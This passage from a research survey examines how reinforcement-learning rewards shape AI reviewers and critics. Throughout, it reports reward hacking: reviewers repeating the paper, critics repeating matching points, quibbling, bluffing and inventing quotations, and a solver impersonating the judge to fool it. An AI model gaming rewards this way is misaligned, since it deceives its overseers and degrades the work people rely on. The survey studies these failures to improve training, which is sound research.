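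Taechoyotin and Acuna trained a second version with weights based on people's choices between pairs of reviews. Word overlap with the paper received 8.67 of the total weight of 9, and criticism received 0.01. The resulting reviews shared more words with the papers, but the researchers found them too long, repetitive and hard to understand.

People may have preferred reviews with more overlap with the paper because a reviewer who discusses a paper in detail uses more of its vocabulary. A model rewarded for overlap can achieve the same overlap by repeating the paper. The weights were also uncertain. They came from only 130 comparisons, and fitting them another way gave criticism a weight of 1.41 instead of 0.01.

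Rewards also competed with one another in a later system, *REM-CTX* (Taechoyotin and Acuna, 2026). It kept the nine parts, weighted them equally, and added rewards for using information about a paper's figures and novelty. During training, the criticism score tended to fall when the scores for praise, importance and results rose. With equal weights, a model that loses 0.1 on criticism and gains 0.1 on each of the other three gets a higher total reward. Taechoyotin and Acuna suggest grouping related parts, which could help by keeping several overlapping rewards from outweighing criticism.

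### Rewarding depth and grounding

Fang and colleagues gave their model a more demanding reward. A judge scored each review for technical depth (how far it engaged with the paper's methods and experiments) and grounding (how well it tied its criticisms to the paper's content). The reward also covered the rating, the use of valid commands and completeness. A complete review had to list at least one weakness, so the model lost reward if it listed none.

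They also changed how the model read the paper. It chose one section at a time and kept a log of the paper's claims and the model's open questions and findings. It could revise an entry when later evidence contradicted it, and every strength or weakness in the final review had to cite the log. For example, if the introduction claimed that a method worked across many fields, the model could record the claim as unverified and then look for the relevant experiments.

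This model found 27% of the planted errors. Other systems that used a far larger model without special training found 15% to 21%. The best comparison is the researchers' own version of ReviewRL, which started from the same model and had the same rewards but found only 17%. The ten-point difference therefore probably comes from how the model read the papers, not from what the judge rewarded.

It is harder to tell how much the rewards for depth and grounding contributed. Reinforcement learning raised the model's average quality score from 0.19 to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, but much of that gain came from better formatting, as the share of valid reviews rose from 29.2% to 98.7%. Among valid reviews, the score rose by 0.15, and even this smaller gain combines the effects of several rewards.

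A well-grounded comment can also be wrong. Two people checked 120 points from the model's reviews against its log and the papers. The log supported 98.3% of the points, but only 84.2% were based on log entries that described the paper correctly. The model sometimes read a number from the wrong row of a table, or gave a result an explanation that the authors had never offered. In other cases it recorded a planted error in its log but left it out of the review, so a judge that saw only the review would have missed the model's best finding.

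### More substance or a better fit to the judge?

A rising reward shows that training worked as intended, but the reviews may have improved only in ways that the reward measures. The evidence that goes beyond the reward varies widely:

| System | Source of the reward for content | Automated test | Tests by people or with planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| REMOR | Topic scores and word overlap | The same scores | None |
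| ReviewRL | A Qwen judge | A Llama judge | 17% of planted errors found by a later version |
| InternReviewer | Similarity to human reviews | The same measure and a similar one | Preference over human reviews rose from 80% to 85% |
| ActReview | GPT-5.4 with separate rubrics | GPT-5.4 and Claude | Better revisions, similar accuracy |
| ProReviewer | A GPT-OSS judge | Three other judges | Preferred in most comparisons; 27% of planted errors found |

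REMOR has the weakest evidence, because its reviews scored highly on the same formula the model was trained to maximise. Taechoyotin and Acuna acknowledge that experts still need to test the result.

InternReviewer shows how a training reward can differ from human opinion. The similarity measure used in training gave its reviews an average score of −0.91, well above the −2.05 for GPT-5.2's. But people preferred GPT-5.2's reviews to human ones in 90% of comparisons, slightly more often than they preferred InternReviewer's. With so few comparisons, GPT-5.2's lead could easily be chance, but there is no sign that people found InternReviewer's reviews much better.

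In *ActReview*, GPT-5.4 wrote the rubrics, scored the training responses and judged the results, so it could have favoured a model trained on its own standards. To check this, *ActReview* repeated one set of comparisons with Claude and with people as judges. The trained model's criticisms beat those of an older reviewing model 73.6% of the time according to GPT-5.4, 72.9% according to Claude and 72.8% according to the human raters. This close agreement makes it unlikely that a bias peculiar to GPT-5.4 explains the gain.

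Agreement between judges doesn't rule out a preference they share with people, such as one for neatly organised advice. The researchers tested for that preference by telling GPT-5.1 to organise its suggestions by what to change, where and how. People then preferred the trained model's suggestions in 57.1% of comparisons overall, about the same as the 56.8% without that instruction, and the trained model's lead on technical accuracy grew. Neat organisation therefore doesn't seem to explain why people liked its suggestions.

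The test with planted errors gives the strongest evidence of better fault-finding, because reviewers get no credit for tone or organisation. But even the best system missed nearly three quarters of the errors. Researchers could test for generic comments more directly by swapping reviews between papers, as Liang and colleagues did with GPT-4's feedback, and comparing the results before and after training.

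### From reviewing models to general assistants

All this evidence comes from models trained specifically to review papers, mostly in machine learning. Most had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and InternReviewer had 30 billion. The experiments show that, in models of this size, some rewards fail to improve criticism and others can encourage repetition, praise or overly broad sentences.

Generic reviews by general assistants might have the same cause, but the developers of the leading assistants don't publish enough about their rewards to test this. These developers also use examples written by people and rewards based on preferences. If raters punish a visible mistake more than an empty comment, or don't have time to check whether a specific objection is true, training could favour empty comments. A vague prompt or missing information could also produce generic reviews.

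General training doesn't always lead to generic criticism either. Fichtl and colleagues gave three general models the same instructions, and Llama 4 Scout used stock phrases far more often than GPT-5. More capable models may have less to gain from generic comments. In the illustration with invented numbers, the generic comment loses its advantage once specific comments are true often enough. The newest models that Ghosh and colleagues tested tended to concentrate on fine statistical details and material in the appendix. Their criticism may still be superficial if those details don't matter, but a reward that favours vague comments wouldn't explain it.

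## What do critics learn when they are rewarded for finding or fixing flaws?

Developers who train a model to criticise other models' answers can often check part of the result against a known answer, a program's tests or a record of which answer people preferred. These checks reward generic comments less than most rewards for reviewing papers do, but critics have still learned superficial ways to raise their scores.

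### The right choice for the wrong reason

One kind of critic reads two answers, writes a critique of both and chooses the better one. Developers usually reward only the choice. With two options, the critic can often choose correctly by luck, and training then reinforces whatever critique it wrote.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' critiques with human ones and found that 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's came with a flawed critique. In one example, a critic judged two answers about the causes of the French Revolution to be accurate and preferred the better organised one. A human preferred the same answer because the other got the history wrong. The percentages may be somewhat high, since a valid point that the human didn't make could count against a critique.

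The researchers therefore also rewarded the critique itself. GPT-5-mini picks out the main points in the critic's text and the human's, and measures how well they match. The critic earns the extra reward only if the match is good enough and the critic's choice is right.

### Too many criticisms, then the same one again

Wang and colleagues first rewarded the critic for recall, the share of the human's points that it also made. The critic learned to write far too many criticisms, and its results on benchmarks got worse even as its reward rose. The researchers then used F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of the critic's points that match the human's. After longer training, the critic began repeating the same criticism, and its reward for critiques kept rising while its choices got worse.

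They give no counts for either failure, so the figures here are invented. Suppose the human made two main points:

| Critique | Criticisms | Criticisms counted as matches | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 | 1 | 50% | 25% | 0.33 |
| Long list | 20 | 2 | 100% | 10% | 0.18 |
| Repetitive | 9 | 6 (one criticism, six times) | 50% | 67% | 0.57 |

Under recall, the long list scores twice as much as the short critique, because its 18 unmatched criticisms don't lower the score. F1 removes that advantage by penalizing unmatched criticisms. But the repetitive critique is the short one with its only matching criticism repeated five more times. If GPT-5-mini counts every copy as a match, the critique's F1 exceeds 0.5 and the critic earns the extra reward.

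To fix this, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to check for repeated arguments before scoring. In the example, the six copies would again count as one criticism, and F1 would return to 0.33. The researchers don't report how much the fix helped.

Recall had looked like the best measure before training. On 49 critiques the researchers had labelled as correct or incorrect, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 94% of the time using recall, but only 73% when asked directly whether the critique was correct. So a measure can work well on existing critiques and still fail when a model is trained to score higher on it.

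The finished reward helped. A critic with 7 billion parameters averaged 63.4% across seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6% without the reward for critiques. (The paper reports 64.8%, but its seven scores average 63.4%.) When Gemini 2.5 Pro revised programs using only the critic's advice, 87.2% passed their tests, compared with 82.3% when the critic had learned from choices alone.

The critic also used "incorrect" and "unusable" more often, and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often. But the critic trained on choices alone used "specific" more, so word counts are a poor guide to how specific a critique is.

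### Turning human critiques into reusable criteria

Human critiques are expensive, and most datasets record only which answer people preferred. In October 2026, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, described a way to get more out of a small number of critiques. Their training data had 60,000 pairs of answers, with human critiques for 12,000 of them. One model learned from those critiques to list the key points that a good critique of a particular pair should make. Another learned to mark each key point as matched, missing or incorrect in the critic's text. The critique's score is then:

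2 × matched / (2 × matched + missing + 2 × incorrect)

A critic scores higher by leaving out a key point than by misstating it. Suppose there are four key points, and a critique gets two right, leaves one out and misstates one. It scores 4/7, or 0.57. If it had left out the misstated point too, it would have two matched and two missing points and score 4/6, or 0.67.

Repeating a point can't raise this score, because each key point counts only once. But criticisms outside the list don't affect the score, so a critic could add trivial or false ones without losing marks. There is no sign that this happened on a large scale, since the trained critic wrote about as much as competing ones.

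As in Wang and colleagues' method, a critic gets credit for its critique only if it also chooses the right answer. If it chooses the wrong answer in every attempt at a pair, it revises one of those attempts using the marked list as a guide, but doesn't see which answer people preferred.

After this training, a critic with 4 billion parameters averaged 69.2% on seven benchmarks, compared with 66.3% using Wang and colleagues' method and 65.9% using a reward for choices and correct format alone. In a larger critic, 17% of correct choices came with unreliable critiques, compared with 26% without the key-point reward. By another measure, the larger critic's critiques still had little in common with human ones, with an average F1 of 19.4 out of 100, up from 15.0.

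The criteria didn't carry over to new pairs without further training. Li and colleagues kept updating the model that wrote the criteria, rewarding it when critiques with the right choice scored higher on them. When they stopped those updates, the larger critic's average fell from 70.3% to 66.7%, slightly below the 67.4% it reached without any criteria.

### Rewarding the critic for the corrected answer

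A critic of computer code can be scored without human critiques, by testing whether its advice leads to a working program. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a critic called CTRL this way:

1. A generator writes a program, and a computer runs the problem's tests on it.
2. The generator writes a critique of the program with the test results as a hint. If the program fails only some tests, the hint includes the exact error message. The critic then learns to write such critiques without the hints.
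3. The critic writes several critiques of a program without seeing any test results. The generator, which stays unchanged, revises the program once for each critique.
4. A critique earns 1 if the revised program passes every test and 0 otherwise. Training makes critiques that score above the group's average more likely.

Both models started as Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model. The results on CodeContests, a set of competition problems, are shares of all the problems:

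| What the generator received | Programs that passed | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first attempt) | 7.88% | – | – |
| Test results without a critique | 8.97% | 2.42% | 1.33% |
| Critique from the untrained model | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| Critique after fine-tuning (step 2) | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| Critique after reinforcement learning (step 4) | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |

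The fine-tuned critic fixed more programs than the untrained one, but it also broke about 38% of the programs that had been correct (3.03 out of 7.88). Reinforcement learning cut that to 11%. The resulting critic also helped more than the raw test results did, even though the generator can see from those results when its program is wrong. This suggests that the critic's advice contained more than a correct verdict. After five rounds of critique and revision, 16.24% of the programs passed.

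The CTRL critic learned what worked for one generator and one set of tests. When GPT-4o wrote and revised the programs, CTRL's advice helped on CodeContests, but on a different benchmark, LiveCodeBench, 33.4% of programs passed with its advice, compared with 35.4% with advice from the untrained model. With the original generator, 16.6% of revised programs on LiveCodeBench ran out of time, compared with 10.5% of first attempts, although more of the revised programs passed overall.

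### Too timid or too aggressive

A reward for the corrected answer doesn't directly reward the critic for judging the original answer. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, tested what happens as a result. They trained critics on school mathematics problems with three versions of the reward:

- **Final answer:** 1 if the revised answer is right, and 0 if it is wrong.
- **Improvement:** the revised answer's score minus the original's, so spoiling a right answer costs a point.
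- **Correction:** 1 for fixing a wrong answer, 0.2 for keeping a right one, and 0 if the revised answer is wrong.

An invented example shows which critic each reward favours. Suppose a model solves 66 of 100 problems. One critic approves every answer. An aggressive critic always demands changes, which fixes 12 wrong answers and spoils 15 correct ones. A careful critic also fixes 12 but spoils only 3.

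| Critic | Final-answer reward | Improvement reward | Correction reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 66 | 0 | 13.2 |
| Always demands changes | 63 | −3 | 22.2 |
| Careful | 75 | 9 | 24.6 |

The careful critic earns the most reward in every column, but it has to identify which answers are wrong. A critic that can't do this earns more by approving everything under the final-answer and improvement rewards, and by demanding changes under the correction reward.

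Xi and colleagues observed the same pattern. Critics trained with the final-answer or improvement reward preserved right answers but left many errors in place. Those trained with the correction reward fixed more errors but spoiled more right answers. With each reward, the critic got better at recognising either right answers or wrong ones, and worse at recognising the other kind. The final-answer and improvement rewards probably had similar effects because they differ only by the original answer's score, which no critique can change.

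Critique-RL trains a critic first to judge answers and then to help improve them. In the first stage, the critic receives a reward of 1 if it correctly judges the original answer, regardless of the advice it gives. In the second, it receives a reward based on the final answer, plus 0.2 for a correct judgment, and a penalty keeps it from drifting too far from the first-stage critic.

On the MATH benchmark, a model with 3 billion parameters solved 36.9% of the problems alone, 46.1% with a critic trained by CTRL's method, and 48.6% with one trained by Critique-RL's. The two critics differed more in the accuracy of their verdicts, which were right 69.3% of the time for CTRL and 82.8% for Critique-RL.

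Both kinds of reward mattered. The model reached 45.9% after the first stage alone, which fits the earlier evidence that a critic can give the right verdict with a poor explanation. It reached 47.6% without the first stage but with both rewards in the second. On this benchmark, much of the benefit came from rewarding verdicts at all, and a smaller part came from doing so in a separate stage.

### Paying only for confirmed faults

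*RLAC* (2025) trains a critic to name one specific fault, such as a false statement in a biography or an input that makes a program fail. The critic earns a reward only if an outside check confirms the fault. For biographies, the check compares the statement with Wikipedia. The model that wrote the text earns a reward when the critic fails to find a real fault, so the two train against each other.

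The results depended on the quality of both the check and the critic. Before training, 61.9% of the facts in a model's biographies were correct. When the researchers replaced the check's verdicts with random ones, the share fell to 60.7%. With a critic that never changed, the share rose to 82.5%, but partly because the model wrote less, and the number of correct facts per biography fell from 19.6 to 17.8. With a critic that kept learning, the share was almost as high (81.7%) and the number of correct facts rose to 21.6.

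### A critic that has to persuade a judge

When no outside check exists, another model can decide whether a criticism succeeds. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, August 2026) tested this on difficult mathematics problems. One copy of a model writes a solution, and another copy criticises it. A weaker judge, which never changes, reads both and gives eight separate verdicts. If six verdicts favour the solution, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25.

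The researchers used the right answers only to measure the results. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 60% of the way through training, almost every solution included text that impersonated the judge or an opponent.

With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver kept its accuracy after peaking at 74.7%, compared with a peak of 72.6% without a critic. Rewarding the solver directly for right answers gave 77.3%. The lasting accuracy matters more than the two-point gain, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

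Criticism improved the solver's training, but the critic improved only for about the first quarter of training. Kenton and colleagues measured this by pairing solvers with critics from earlier and later in training. Critics learned to point out steps that the solver had really skipped, but they also learned to quibble about a problem's wording, for example by asking whether its numbers had to be real.

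The reward explains the quibbling. If the critic confirms that a correct solution is right, all eight verdicts will probably favour the solver, and the critic gets no reward. If a quibble turns even one verdict against the solver, the critic gets 0.125. The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions and often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely did.

Length was an even bigger problem. In early experiments without a word limit, critiques grew much longer, and the critic won almost every time because the judge favored long text. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this but leave less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem.

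To find out whether the critic could do better, the researchers trained it with the right answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but improved slowly when it was rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or too hard to change.

### Comparing the rewards

In the table, "possible" marks behaviour that the reward would allow but that the researchers did not report.

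| Study | What the reward counts | Superficial behaviour it invites | What checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, recall | Human points that the critic also made | Long lists of criticisms | Precision |
| Wang and colleagues, F1 | Overlap with human points | Repeating a criticism that matches | Treating repeats as one |
| Li and colleagues | Key points matched, missing or misstated | Possible: extra criticisms outside the list | People's choice between the answers |
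| Xie and colleagues | Revised programs that pass | Possible: approving doubtful programs | Tests, and the share of right programs spoiled |
| Xi and colleagues, first stage | Right verdicts | Possible: right verdicts with poor reasons | The second stage's reward for right final answers |
| *RLAC* | One confirmed fault | Possible: choosing minor faults that are easy to confirm | Wikipedia or a test case |
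| Kenton and colleagues | Verdicts against the solution | Quibbles, bluffs and long critiques | Word limits and, for a weak judge, a reply from the solver |

### Do these lessons carry over to papers and arguments?

The problems with counting probably apply to reviews too. A model rewarded for matching the weaknesses in human reviews could raise its score by listing many points or repeating them, just as it could with short answers. A critic can also get an accept-or-reject decision right by luck.

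Human critiques are a weaker standard for papers, though, because reviewers of the same paper mostly raise different criticisms. Wang and colleagues warn that their method may not transfer to open-ended tasks without ground truth.

Rewarding corrections is harder still, because no test shows whether a revised argument is better. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) used a judge instead, on tasks that included dialogue and summaries. A model revised each answer five times using a critique, and the critique's reward was how often the judge preferred the revision to the original.

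In their experiments, GPT-4 preferred models' revised answers 72.6% of the time when the models revised without a critique, 75.8% with critiques from an untrained critic, and 84.3% with critiques from the trained critic. Training clearly helped, but even an empty critique could get most of the reward, because the judge tends to favor revised text. Developers could subtract the no-critique baseline from the reward.

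When Yu and colleagues trained a critic on a judge's preferences between critiques, it wrote thorough critiques, but their suggestions were often vague. In 200 comparisons, people preferred the critiques from the revision-based training 38% to 29.5%, with the rest tied. They preferred the resulting revisions by a wider margin, 47.5% to 27%, so comparing the critiques alone didn't show the full difference in their usefulness.

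Some criticisms of papers can still be checked. For the paper on the reading program, a computer could rerun the test using each school's average score and confirm that the difference is no longer significant. The approach in *RLAC* could reward a critic for finding that fault, but it couldn't easily settle whether one year of follow-up is long enough or whether the research question matters. A critic rewarded only for confirmed faults might then learn to report a wrong number in a table rather than a serious but debatable objection. If experts or models confirmed the faults instead, the reward would be only as reliable as their judgments.

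Debate needs no such confirmation, but Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble separating persuasive arguments from sound ones in subjective fields. A word limit may not seriously limit many criticisms, since the objection about schools takes only about 50 words. In peer review, authors already reply to criticism in their rebuttals. With the weakened judge, letting the solver answer the critic raised accuracy almost to the level the normal judge reached without a reply. But the solver's replies became more manipulative, with bold text, capital letters and accusations against the critic.
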